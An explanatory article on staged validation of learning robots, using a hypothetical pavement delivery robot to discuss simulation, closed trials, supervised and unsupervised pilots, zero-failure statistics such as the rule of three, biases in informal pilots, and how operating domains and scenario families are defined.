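# Staged validation of learning robots: from simulation benchmarks to limited public pilots

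## What staged validation is and how the stages fit together

Staged validation is a method for testing robots that learn their behaviour from data. Developers run the robot first in simulation, then on closed ground, then in public with a human supervisor beside it, and finally in a small public pilot with no supervisor on hand. After each stage, they decide whether the robot may go on to the next, using criteria they wrote down beforehand.

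Staged validation is most developed in automated driving. In June 2026 the United Nations adopted the first global rules for driverless systems, which require manufacturers to use credible test environments, show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, and keep monitoring performance once the vehicles are in service (UN News, 2026). Makers of other robots have less guidance. Safety standards for industrial robots cover learned behaviour only to a limited extent, according to *ROBOGATE* (2026), a proposal for checking learned robots before release.

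### Why a design review is not enough

A conventional factory robot follows instructions that one engineer wrote and another can read. A learning robot follows a policy, a learned program that turns what the robot senses into actions. The policy is usually a neural network, a very large set of numbers that training has adjusted to fit the data. An inspector can print out all the numbers and still not find a rule about pedestrians, because the network contains no such written rule. To find out how reliably the robot responds to pedestrians, someone has to test it in situations that involve them.

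Small changes in sensor input can change what a policy does, sometimes drastically. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested six published policies for robot arms on simulated household-style tasks. Under standard conditions, all six succeeded between 96.5% and 98.1% of the time. The team then applied disturbances from *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a test set that varies the camera, the lighting, the layout of objects and the robot's starting state. One policy's success rate fell to 40% when the camera was moved, and another's fell to 38% when the robot's starting state varied. Changes in lighting lowered most of the policies' success rates by only a few percentage points.

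Averages can also hide how many individual outcomes have changed. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) compared 80 pairs of household runs that were identical except for one disturbance. The mildest shift in the robot's starting position turned 14 successes into failures and 8 failures into successes. More than a quarter of the outcomes flipped, but the total number of successes fell only from 59 to 53. Some of the flips may be chance, since many policies act partly at random, but a developer who looked only at the total would not have known that so many outcomes needed explaining.

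Not every disturbance does this much harm. *Compact Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments via On-Policy Training and Route-Bearing Output* (2026) tested a navigation policy trained with camera tilts of up to 10 degrees. The policy reached its goal in 62.7% of runs with its training camera and in 56.0% with the camera tilted to 30 degrees, but nobody could have known the drop would be this small before running the test.

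Retraining a robot can invalidate earlier test results. Suppose a robot fails with one unfamiliar container, seen from one angle. The usual fix for even this narrow fault produces a new version of the whole policy, so the developers have to recheck everything the old version could do. *Teach and Grow* (2026) calls this the "retraining tax". The order of training can also change how the robot behaves. In *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026), three users with different preferences, for instance about how fast the robot may move, corrected the same robot in turn. When the researchers reversed the order of the users within each round of training, the final policy matched user C's preferences, where it had previously favoured user A's. A complete list of the training data would therefore not be enough to determine how that robot behaves without a record of the order in which the data was used.

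### An example robot, and the words for testing it

The running example is a hypothetical delivery robot. It weighs 40 kg, travels on pavements, steers using a learned navigation policy and has a top speed of 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace. Its makers want to run a three-month pilot in one district.

Robots much like the example robot already exist. Japan has allowed small, slow delivery robots on public roads since April 2023, according to the country's economy ministry, METI. Their speed limit is six kilometres per hour, slightly above the example robot's maximum. In The Jakarta Post's *Japan rolls out humble and lovable delivery robots* (2023), the robotics professor Yutaka Uchimura said a collision at that speed was relatively unlikely to cause severe injury. He was more concerned about a robot leaving the pavement and colliding with a car.

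Before any test, the makers have to state the robot's operating domain: the places, times, speeds and weather in which it is to work, and the people it will work among. "Pavements" would be far too loose, because it leaves out conditions that directly affect the risk. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of what it takes to justify trust in a robot, rejects labels such as "indoor operation" for the same reason.

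Testers look for conflicts inside the domain. They group situations that share one kind of conflict into a scenario family, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van. A concrete scenario in that family specifies the pedestrian's speed, the distance to the van and the lighting, so that a simulator or a test crew can run it.

A metric is a quantity that the testers measure, and a threshold is the value, fixed before the test, that separates pass from fail. If a school sends pupils home at 38 °C, temperature is the metric and 38 °C is the threshold. For the delivery robot, one metric might be the number of contacts per thousand encounters with pedestrians. Whether a result is good depends on the comparator, which is the performance the testers judge the robot against. For driverless cars, the comparator in the UN rules is a competent and careful human driver, as Inside Global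 Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. The pavement robot has no such ready-made comparator, because pedestrians don't need a licence.

Exposure is how much the robot has operated where it could do harm, counted in miles, hours, trips or encounters. A car that stayed in a garage all year has no crashes on its record because it had no exposure.

### From simulation to the street

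Simulation is fast and repeatable, puts nobody at risk, and suits situations too rare or too dangerous to stage with people. A simulator can run the parked-van conflict thousands of times, with a different walker and gap each time. Training in simulation has also become very fast. *FlashNav* (2026) trained navigation policies for four different robots in 30 to 50 seconds each.

A simulation reproduces only what its builders included. Song, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *In the Driver's Seat*, interviewed testing experts at nine companies that work on automated driving, and one expert pointed out that software simulation cannot expose hardware failures and delays. Simulations can also misrepresent friction. In *NavWAM* (2026), a wheeled robot turned further left than its policy had predicted, probably because of wheel friction, then drifted off its path and collided. Such mismatches can sharply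 reduce a robot's success rate. In *EIDA* (2026), a four-legged robot crossed two indoor obstacle courses without a collision in 4 of 20 runs with a baseline policy, and in all 20 with a policy adapted to how the physical machine carries out its commands. Engineers call this difference between simulated and physical performance the sim-to-real gap. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes*, therefore treat simulation results as necessary for moving on to laboratory trials, but not as proof of reliability in the real world.

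Closed physical trials use the real machine, with its sensors, brakes and delays. The people at risk are staff and volunteers who know they are near a robot under test. Testers can introduce one disturbance at a time. In 200 physical runs for *LIBERO-VPro* (2026), two robot-arm policies did well on normal camera images and much worse under most visual disturbances. On a pick-and-place task, delaying the images from one camera sharply reduced both policies' success rates.

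Tests on closed sites do not include members of the public. *Closed Track Testing To Assess Prototype Level-3 Autonomous Vehicle Readiness* describes how a team in Ohio tested a prototype self-driving vehicle on a closed track, using soft targets and robotic platforms as stand-ins, before taking it onto rural public roads. A soft target can cross at the right speed, but a person might also stop halfway to answer a phone or crouch to pat the robot. Some closed trials include no moving people. The physical tests for *NavWAM* took place only in static scenes, and its developers list behaviour near people as unverified.

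Supervised public operation tests the robot in real encounters and exposes a new group to risk, passers-by who did not volunteer. To protect them, a supervisor can take over or stop the robot, which is called an intervention. Supervision also limits what this stage can show, because after an intervention nobody knows for certain whether the robot would have stopped by itself, and because people may behave differently around a supervised robot.

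The supervisor's location also matters. *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles*, published in 2020 by the engineering standards body SAE International, covers only tests with a driver inside the vehicle. It excludes remote supervision because "too little is published or known about this type of testing". The distinction still applies to robots that nobody can sit in. A supervisor walking beside the robot is a different safeguard from one watching over a video link, and evidence gathered under one does not automatically apply to the other.

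In the limited public pilot, the robot no longer has a supervisor beside it. Passers-by still bear the risk, and nobody is within reach to step in, so the makers limit the place, time, speed, number of robots and total exposure. The pilot shows them how the service would really run, including what happens when a robot gets stuck and a member of the public has to deal with it. A three-month pilot can reveal frequent problems, but it provides much less evidence about rare, severe ones, and a record without injuries may reflect low exposure, cautious use or luck, as *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out. It also reveals little about wear. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues place long-term deployment after the pilot because it exposes maintenance burdens and reliability gaps that short trials rarely reveal.

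In practice, the stages don't follow a strict order. Song and colleagues found that companies return to earlier test environments as their software and scenarios change. *The use of scenarios for safety demonstration* (2023), from the French transport ministry's infrastructure directorate (DGITM), sets out a method that combines simulation, closed-track tests, open-road tests, audits and in-service monitoring. It treats none of the five as enough alone and describes their use as continuous and iterative. If the delivery robot clips a pushchair in the street, that encounter should become a new scenario in the simulator, and the next version of the policy should be tested on it there before it is used in the street.

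### Gates, and why exposure waits for evidence

A gate is the decision point between two stages, where the developers compare the evidence with thresholds fixed in advance, just as a driving examiner has a list of disqualifying faults before the test begins. Software companies routinely run a hard pass/fail check before each release, but *ROBOGATE* finds no established equivalent in robotics.

Some research uses a simple gate between stages. *FlashNav* took the first version of each policy to reach 85% success in a simulated environment and ran it on the physical robot. Each of the four robots then reached its goal in five out of five runs among furniture and boxes. Whether a threshold is suitable depends on the stage it opens. This one admits a policy that fails in up to 15% of simulated runs, which is tolerable when a failure means a scraped chair but would be reckless for a robot about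 to enter a public pavement.

The argument for tying exposure to evidence starts with who is harmed by a mistake. A fault in simulation wastes computing time. On closed ground, it may damage a dummy or bruise an engineer who knew the risk. On the pavement, it may injure a passer-by who had no part in the test. Scale makes this worse because every robot in a fleet runs the same policy, so a learned fault, unlike one human courier's bad habit, is present in every robot from the first day.

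Some evidence about the public can only come from the public, so a strict rule of no exposure without evidence would prevent public testing from ever starting. Developers therefore increase exposure in small steps. At each gate, they ask for the evidence that the safer stage could have produced, and they allow only as much new exposure as that evidence supports. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* sets the condition that a claim about the robot must hold up under each increase in realism and exposure before the robot advances. California similarly issues separate permits for testing self-driving cars with a driver, testing them without one, and deploying them.

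Passing the last gates rarely depends on a single number. Developers bring the evidence together in a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place. A teacher planning a school trip to the beach might make a similar argument by pointing out that the beach has a lifeguard, there is an adult for every six children, and last year's trip followed the same plan without trouble. In the UN rules, the safety case consists of claims, arguments and supporting evidence, and an authority reviews it, according to Inside Global Tech. Japan's co-chair of the group that drafted the rules told a UN session in March 2026 that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs.

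That leaves much to the judgement of whoever reads the case. It also makes it more valuable to fix thresholds in advance, because a developer who picks the pass mark after seeing the results can argue that almost any result is good enough.

### Ranking many robots and deciding about one

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare many systems, whereas validation supports a decision about one system in one place. A magazine's ranking of winter tyres helps a driver choose a brand, but it does not show whether the driver's own worn tyres will grip on a particular hill.

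Rankings can also change with the test conditions. Wang and colleagues tested six policies, three of them under conditions close enough to the official protocol for a strict comparison. Of these three, GR00T-N1.7 scored highest on the undisturbed tasks, with 97.9%, and π0.5 scored lowest, with 96.5%. Averaged over the disturbances, π0.5 led with 85.3%, while GR00T-N1.7 scored 75.1%. A buyer who looked only at the undisturbed scores would have picked the policy that copes less well with disturbances such as a displaced camera. Wang and colleagues decline to combine their measures into one score, which seems right. But all the scores come from simulations of robot arms doing a set of standard tasks.

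*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* requires a deployment decision to be based on a claim that names the exact configuration, the tasks, the robot's body, the environment and the assumptions under which the claim holds. For the delivery robot, the claim would specify this version of the policy, with these cameras at this height, in that district, for those three months. A high score for the same policy on a lighter robot, in a simulation of another city, would be a good reason to try it on this one, but the makers would still have to measure the 40 kg robot's stopping distance on wet pavement.

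## Why impressions from an informal pilot are weak evidence

Suppose the makers of the delivery robot send it on 300 trips through the district with a colleague walking behind. They set no thresholds beforehand and have no plan for covering the operating domain. Nobody gets hurt, and everyone involved is impressed. But by the usual statistical standard, 300 trips without an injury cannot rule out that the robot would injure almost ten people a week in regular service.

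### What 300 clean trips rule out

Let p be the chance that the robot injures someone on any one trip. The chance that a trip passes without injury is 1 − p. If the trips are independent of one another, the chance that n trips in a row pass without injury is (1 − p)^n. The higher the injury rate, the less likely a long clean run becomes. Statisticians conventionally look for the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

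(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For a pilot of 300 trips with no injuries, the zero-failure bound on the injury rate is 0.99%. This is a 95% confidence bound, an upper limit on the true rate computed by a method that is right 95% of the time. A robot with a higher injury rate would have had less than a one-in-twenty chance of finishing the pilot without an injury, so the makers can exclude such rates with 95% confidence, but they cannot exclude lower ones. At 1,000 trips a week, a rate of about 1% means about ten injuries a week. A robot half as dangerous, with about five injuries a week, would still have more than a one-in-five chance of completing 300 trips without an injury.

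Taking logarithms of both sides of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is roughly 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three.

| Trips without injury | Injury rate per trip that the record cannot exclude | Injuries a week at that rate, with 1,000 trips |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 139 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 58 |
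| 300 | 0.99% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3 |
| 13,000 | 0.023% | 0.23 |

The last row is three months of service at 1,000 trips a week. Even that record leaves room for about one injury a month.

Surgeons ran into the same problem in the 1990s, when some of them published series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch and colleagues reminded them of the rule of three, which they credit to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. They applied it to well-known series of appendix and gallbladder operations that reported no blood vessel injuries leading to death or the loss of a limb. Depending on the series, the true rate of such injuries could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100. They add that the bound is a worst case compatible with the data. Likewise, a smaller robot pilot gives a higher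 bound without the robot being any more dangerous.

The rule can also be used to calculate how many trips a safety claim requires. To show that the robot injures someone on no more than one trip in 100,000, the makers would need 300,000 trips without an injury. At 1,000 trips a week, that would take nearly six years.

### The same sum for cars

The best-known version of this calculation concerns driverless cars. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research institute RAND, starts from the 2013 death rate on US roads of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a developer would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, running day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

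That is the easiest case, because it assumes that nobody dies. If the cars really were 20% safer than human drivers, the same fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Reported injuries are much easier to study because they are more frequent. Showing that their rate is no worse than that of human drivers takes 3.9 million injury-free miles, or about two months for the fleet. Test-driving before the cars go on sale can therefore settle questions about common, mostly minor harm, but not about deaths.

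Some statisticians object that the rule of three leaves out everything people knew before the test. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that assessors should use all the information they have, and that it is "better to be candid than conservative". But when a test produces no failures, the estimate depends heavily on the assessors' prior beliefs.

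*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) describes a cautious way to combine earlier evidence with road testing. The assessor states only a limited belief, such as 90% confidence that the car is already a hundred times safer than human drivers, and the calculation uses the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with that belief. With 90% confidence, a developer needs 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to show that the car is as safe as human drivers. With only 10% confidence, the developer needs 476 million. Earlier evidence, from simulation or from checks on a simple emergency-stop system, can therefore greatly reduce the road testing needed. The makers who skipped those stages don't have this evidence.

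### When the assumptions fail

All these calculations assume that each trip or mile is independent, that the software stays the same and that conditions don't change. Informal pilots tend to violate all three assumptions.

Failures often come in clusters. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give the example of a self-driving car that makes several mistakes in a row after a sudden change in driving conditions. An early fault can also corrupt a program's internal state and make later failures more likely. A long run without failures may therefore mean only that the robot has not yet entered the conditions in which it fails repeatedly. Salako and Zhao found that, in some scenarios, a record with no failures gives less confidence than a record with some, because a long unbroken run can come from a system whose successes and failures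 arrive in streaks as well as from a very reliable one.

Suppose the delivery robot's 300 trips were ten trips on each of 30 routes, and the route almost entirely determined the outcome. A robot that copes with a broken kerb on Monday will probably cope with it on Tuesday. The makers would then have closer to 30 independent trials than 300, and the bound would rise from about 1% to 9.5%. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning robots, recommends treating the task, run or site as the unit in statistical comparisons when trials share a setup or an operator.

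Software changes also reduce the amount of relevant evidence. If the makers updated the policy after trip 100 and again after trip 200, only the last 100 trips tested the version they want to release, and the bound for that version is about 3%. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts test results in support of a reliability claim only if they come from the same version of the software.

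Pooling results from different software versions might be defensible if the overall failure rate stays roughly constant through updates. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) suggests this could happen if a separate safety system, with no learned parts, prevents most of the harm. A bumper switch that cuts the delivery robot's motor might be such a system, but the makers would have to show that it prevents most of the harm. Showing a steady trend of improvement would not be enough. Zhao and colleagues fitted several forecasting models to 51 months of test data from the driverless-car company Waymo, and they warn that such models cannot establish that the latest update is safe. If that update made the car much worse, the forecast would not change until the next failure.

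Changing conditions have a similar effect. If 285 of the 300 trips were on dry days and 15 were in the rain, the makers have evidence about rain from only 15 trips. The bound for wet weather is 18%.

### How the people involved shape the record

Besides being small, informal pilots tend to make a robot look better than it is, because the people who run, watch and write about them all influence what gets recorded. Running more trips doesn't remove this bias. Three thousand trips on an easy route are little evidence of how the robot would do on a harder one.

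The people running an informal pilot choose where and when the robot goes, and they naturally choose easy conditions, such as a quiet street on a dry morning. This choice can greatly affect the results. *Physical AI* describes *LIBERO-PRO*, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks that varies the objects, starting positions, instructions and surroundings of a standard benchmark. Policies that had scored above 90% on the original tasks fell to 0% on the varied ones.

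Weather can also disable parts of a service that nobody expected it to affect. Tau Robotics, a San Francisco company, rents out humanoid robots to clean people's homes. Its pilot was open to 1,000 households at $30 an hour, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* (2026). Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises a visit booked by an MIT Technology Review reporter. The robot struggled on the front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. A cofounder said it stalled because heat had shut down its remote operator's equipment. A pilot that ran only on cool days would probably have missed this problem.

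A careful supervisor stops the robot before it fails, so a pilot shows fewer failures than the robot would have had on its own. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) gives an idea of how much intervention can hide, although it tested an automatic shield that could override the policy, not a human supervisor. Over 18 real-world runs with the shield on, the robot succeeded 61.1% of the time and hit nothing. With the shield off and everything else the same, it succeeded just as often but collided in 27.8% of runs. Someone who counted only successes and collisions in the shielded runs would not have known that the robot relied on the shield to avoid collisions.

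A robot's makers may take credit for a shield that stays on in service, since it is part of the robot, but the colleague walking behind the delivery robot will not be there later. What the robot would have done alone has to be reconstructed from data recorded before the colleague stepped in. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, note that any such reconstruction depends on the model used. Counting interventions is no substitute. Zhao and colleagues call it potentially dangerous to treat the takeover rate as a measure of safety, partly because developers would then have a reason to improve the rate instead of the car. Supervisors who come to trust a robot may also watch it less closely and step in less often.

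**Bystanders may keep their distance from an unfamiliar robot.** This leaves it few chances to hit them, and they may behave differently once they are used to it. RAND's *To Hit the Road, Driverless Cars Must Be Safe, Not Perfect* (2015) raises the question of whether pedestrians who are used to driverless cars will step out in front of them, confident that they will stop. It offers no data, so the case for this bias is weaker than for the others. The effect could also be the opposite if children crowd around the delivery robot in its first week and ignore it by the tenth. The makers can check by measuring how closely people pass the robot at the start and end of a pilot.

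Observers of a staged or remotely operated demonstration can easily credit a policy with something a person did. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried Neo, a household humanoid made by the company 1X, the robot did none of its tasks autonomously, according to Fortune (2025). Humanoid.guide's *Tau Robotics offers humanoid cleaning service in San Francisco* reports that Tau's chief executive, Alex Koch, said current AI cannot fully control a humanoid and that a person operates the robot from a central location with help from AI. A Tau cofounder told MIT Technology Review that the robot can already vacuum and mop without human help. But a clean kitchen at the end of a visit is evidence about the robot and its operator together, so it does not show how much the robot did on its own.

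A robot can succeed far more often under a human operator than under a learned policy. In AutoRT, a system for collecting robot data in unfamiliar surroundings, remotely operated robots succeeded in 82% of attempts, while a learned policy called RT-2 succeeded in fewer than 5%, according to *Physical AI*. AutoRT matched tasks to what each method could do, so the two figures don't come from identical tests, but they are still a good reason to ask whether a person was controlling the robot during a pilot.

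An informal pilot usually reports its results without a baseline, so readers supply whatever comparison suits them. Between 2009 and 2015, for example, Google's self-driving cars covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode and had 11 crashes, two of them with injuries. Kalra and Paddock put the reported crash rate of US drivers at 190 per 100 million miles, which would mean two or three crashes over the same distance. The two counts are not directly comparable, because people don't report every crash and seven of Google's 11 were too minor to require a report to the authorities. A more careful comparison, which Kalra and Paddock cite, found that Google's cars might have fewer crashes involving only property damage than human drivers do. The cars had not driven far enough to support conclusions about injuries or deaths.

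Impressions from an informal pilot are weak evidence if nobody defined success beforehand. The reporter's second cleaning from Tau went more smoothly than the first, but the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over. Some people would call that visit a success and others would not. The choice of definition can change the result. *SafeStage* (2026) tested four policies for handling objects and found that 23.9% of all runs completed the task but broke its safety requirement. Retries matter too. *Physical AI* points out that a robot that succeeds 90% of the time with several attempts is not the same as one that succeeds 90% of the time on the first attempt.

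The roboticist Benjie Holson published a list of household challenges for humanoids, from opening a door with a round knob to hanging up a dress shirt, and demonstrated them himself. He expected robots to need years, but Scientific American reports that a San Francisco company's robot proved him wrong within months. That result is easier to trust than most demonstrations because Holson chose the tasks before the robot attempted them.

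The company that runs a pilot usually also decides what to record and publish, so even an honest report can omit important figures. Tau says its robots can adapt to individual homes, but the news report behind humanoid.guide's *Tau Robotics offers humanoid home cleaning at $30 an hour* did not independently evaluate the company's claims, and gave neither the number of robots nor any measure of their autonomy. Without such figures, an outsider cannot calculate a failure rate.

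Correcting for sparse records is also harder than it seems. A safety monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a real danger. Salako and Muhammad found that when a log records only that the monitor failed, an assessor who assumes the worst to be careful can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. A robot's own log can also be badly wrong. One park robot logged 219 items where a panel had planted 23.

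### One bad trip against many good ones

Informal pilots are still useful because they are good at revealing hazards that nobody had imagined. During one visit to a reporter's flat, the robot was fine but the remote operator's equipment overheated, which an engineer would have been unlikely to include in a test scenario. Kalra and Paddock are sceptical about test-driving, but suggest that pilot studies may be "an essential intermediate step" before widespread use.

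A pilot can also refute a safety claim far more easily than it can support one. Suppose the makers say that the delivery robot injures someone on one trip in 100,000, while a critic suspects the true rate is one in 1,000. The chance of completing 300 trips without an injury is 99.7% at the makers' rate and 74% at the critic's. An injury-free pilot is therefore only about 1.3 times as likely if the makers are right, so it should barely change anyone's opinion. The chance of an injury within 300 trips is about 0.3% at the makers' rate and 26% at the critic's, which makes an injury roughly 87 times as likely if the critic is right.

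"Refute" is slightly too strong, because even a very safe robot will sometimes have an accident early on. A company might reasonably call it bad luck and ask to carry on testing. Zhao and colleagues calculated how many more miles without a death a car developer would need to make up for a single death, if its goal were to be a hundred times safer than human drivers. The longer the developer's clean record before the death, the closer that number gets to about nine billion. This figure applies only if the company leaves the car as it is. If it fixes the fault, it has a new version, and much of the old record no longer applies.

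A single failure can disprove a claim about a robot without any statistics. If the delivery robot drives straight at a person in a wheelchair because it has classified the wheelchair as a bench, its makers have learned that their claim that it detects wheelchair users is false, at least in that situation. The claim would still be false however many times the robot passed people on foot without incident.

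### What makes a pilot informative

Most of the remedies take little effort if the makers adopt them before the first trip. They define an injury, a contact and a completed delivery in writing, and state whether a second attempt counts. They keep one version of the policy throughout, or treat each version as a separate pilot. They spread the trips across the routes, hours and weather in which the service will run, and count exposure separately for each, so that the results of 285 dry trips do not mask those of 15 wet ones. They also collect the same measurements for a comparator, perhaps a human courier with a trolley on the same pavements.

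The log has to include the trips that went badly, every intervention, and the sensor data from the seconds before each intervention. Someone outside the company should be able to read the log. The plan should also include rules for stopping the pilot, because they are much harder to agree on after an accident.

It helps to ask questions that the pilot is large enough to answer. If the delivery robot needs help on 30 of the 300 trips, and the trips are reasonably independent, the true rate probably lies between about 7% and 13%. That is precise enough to decide how many staff the service needs, or whether the robot can handle the district's kerbs.

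A clean record can then justify a modest next step. Salako and Muhammad describe confidence bootstrapping, in which each period of safe operation supports a cautious prediction about a limited period ahead. After 300 clean trips, the makers would ask whether the robot is likely to get through the next hundred safely, rather than whether it is safe enough for 1,000 trips a week indefinitely. They would use the results of those hundred trips to decide about the hundred after that.

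## Defining the operating domain and building the scenario families

The makers of the delivery robot have to write down the conditions it will operate in before they can spread test trips across them. They then list what could go wrong in those conditions and turn each hazard into test scenarios. Anything they leave out affects every later stage, because no scenario will test for it.

### Writing down the operating domain

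A vehicle's surroundings contain far more than it can handle. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) therefore separates the surroundings as a whole from the "operational design domain", the part in which engineers have designed the vehicle to work safely. Engineers specify that part as a set of statements about attributes such as road type or weather, which they take from a standard classification, ISO 34503. The same method works for a pavement. The delivery robot's makers might begin like this:

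| Attribute | Inside the domain | Outside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | Paved footways at least 1.8 m wide, marked crossings | Gravel, steps, cycle lanes |
| Time | 8 am to 9 pm, including dusk | Night, and the Saturday market |
| Weather | Dry, or rain up to 4 mm an hour, above 3 °C | Heavier rain, snow, ice, fog |
| Speed | Up to 1.5 metres per second | Anything faster |
| People | Anyone on the pavement, including children, wheelchair users and people with dogs | Nobody |

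A limit is useful only if someone can tell when the robot has crossed it. A limit of 4 mm of rain an hour is easier to check than "light rain" because it can be measured with a rain gauge. The makers also have to decide what the robot does if the rain becomes heavy during a delivery. They then need to test the robot's trip home in heavy rain, even though heavy rain is outside the operating domain.

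The bottom row has no exclusions because the makers can choose the robot's hours but can't control who else uses the pavement. A toddler could still reach the wheels even if the operating domain were restricted to adults.

### Listing hazards, including indirect ones

It helps to start a hazard list with what could be harmed instead of what the robot does. *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (2026) gives the example of a humanoid robot putting a can on a table in a kindergarten. Developers first list the assets, which include the furniture, the robot and the kindergarten's reputation as well as the children and staff. They then list how the task exposes those assets to harm. For example, a falling object could hit a child, or a child could reach into the robot's path. Finally, they turn each exposure into a sequence of events. In one, the robot sets the can down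 2 cm from the edge, a child runs past and bumps the table, and the can falls. A rule that keeps objects 10 cm from the edge would leave some margin for such bumps.

For the delivery robot, the same steps can uncover harm that involves no collision with the robot and so would not appear in its contact count. For example, a blind pedestrian following the building line with a cane might find the robot blocking the way, step around it and off the kerb, and walk into the path of a van.

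*Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues, 2026) reports on three years of evaluating robots in a park, a pedestrian underpass and a library. It notes that a litter-collecting robot could pick up someone's medical supplies, or push over a charcoal grill and scatter the embers. *ROBOSHACKLES* (2026), a data set for teaching robots to avoid injuring people, sorts indirect harm into fire, electrical, water and falling hazards. Turning on a tap, for example, is harmless unless the sink is already full. The delivery robot's hazard list should also include its cargo, which might be hot soup.

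Industrial standards leave out many of the people who use a pavement. As Memmesheimer and colleagues explain, these standards are written for healthy working adults who know the risks of their workplace, and they address harm to one person at a time. A small child may not recognise the danger or be able to get out of the way.

Standards for other robots have similar gaps. Salvini, Paez Granados and Billard (2021) argue that ISO 13482, the 2014 standard for personal care robots, lacks requirements to protect pedestrians and bystanders because it assumes that homes and offices present the same hazards as public places. Loughborough University's *Clearer rules needed to keep home care robots safe, ethical and effective* describes a report warning that industrial and hospital standards do not adequately cover homes with children, pets and untrained users. However, according to UL Standards &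 Engagement's *How Standards are Making Robots Safe for Public and Commercial Spaces*, one standard written for these spaces sets speed limits and obstacle detection requirements according to a robot's height and mass, and considers vulnerable people.

Memmesheimer and colleagues found that existing test objects imitated adult legs but not children or walking aids, so they built stand-ins for a five-year-old, both standing and squatting, and for a hiking pole, since a robot that ignores a pole could make the pole's user fall. They used a chrome pipe 1.1 cm thick to represent the leg of a grill. On an artificial lawn, the park robot's camera detected the objects in most instances but missed the grill leg. The robot's safety-rated equipment relied on a bumper and did not include the camera.

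The same tests showed why a hazard list has to cover every mode of operation. The park robot moved faster under remote control than on its own, and at the higher speed its impact force exceeded the acceptable limit. If staff can drive the delivery robot home by remote control, the hazard list needs separate entries for that mode.

Developers also tend to cut hazards that their test equipment cannot reproduce. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026), a simulated test of household hazards, started with 57 items and kept 17. It merged a few duplicates and removed many items that a tabletop robot arm could not cause, such as subsidence. It removed others that the simulator could not show, including bodily fluids and food stored at the wrong temperature. This is reasonable for a benchmark, but the delivery robot's makers would have to keep such items on the list and assign each to another kind of test,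 or state in the safety case that they are untested.

### Three levels of scenario

Engineers describe scenarios at three levels of detail: functional, logical and concrete. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) uses these levels and traces them to PEGASUS, a German research project on automated driving.

A functional scenario describes a situation in words, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van as the robot approaches. A logical scenario turns the description into parameters with ranges, such as a pedestrian speed of 0.5 to 3 metres per second and a distance from the robot of 0.5 to 4 metres when the pedestrian appears. In one concrete scenario within those ranges, a child one metre tall runs out at 2 metres per second, 1.8 metres ahead of a robot travelling at 1.2 metres per second, on wet paving at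 dusk.

Some engineers add a level between functional and logical, where the description in words becomes a formal one that a computer can read. Ortega, Wiest and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Replicable Simulation-Based Robot Validation through Provenance*, using a small wheeled robot in simulated buildings. One file describes the task of driving to a given point. Another specifies what may vary, including the start and goal, the number of obstacles, the sensor noise and the loss of messages between parts of the software. The test software then generates files that set every value. Ortega and colleagues record which files produced which results, because otherwise a tester might not know whether a surprising result came from the robot or the test set-up.

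The number of concrete scenarios grows quickly. If the parked-van scenario has eight parameters and the testers try five values of each, there are 5^8 = 390,625 combinations. At ten seconds a run, one simulator would need 45 days to cover this one scenario family. With ten values of each parameter, there would be 100 million combinations, and the same simulator would need almost 32 years. More computers help, but a ninth parameter with ten values would multiply the work by ten.

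### How Waymo builds its scenarios

Kusano and colleagues describe how Waymo chose which scenarios to test before it started driverless service in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix. The method, Collision Avoidance Testing, covers situations in which another road user does something surprising and the car has to brake or swerve. Waymo compares the car's results with those from a model of an attentive human driver. It uses other methods for problems such as sensor failures. The paper describes the method as it stood in 2022, and Kusano and colleagues expected it to keep changing.

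The process starts with a scenario description language, a fixed vocabulary for road users, their starting and ending positions, their manoeuvres, traffic signals and road features. Combining the terms systematically produces situations that people might not think of when brainstorming. A version for pavements with eight kinds of road user, six movements and seven places would produce 336 combinations.

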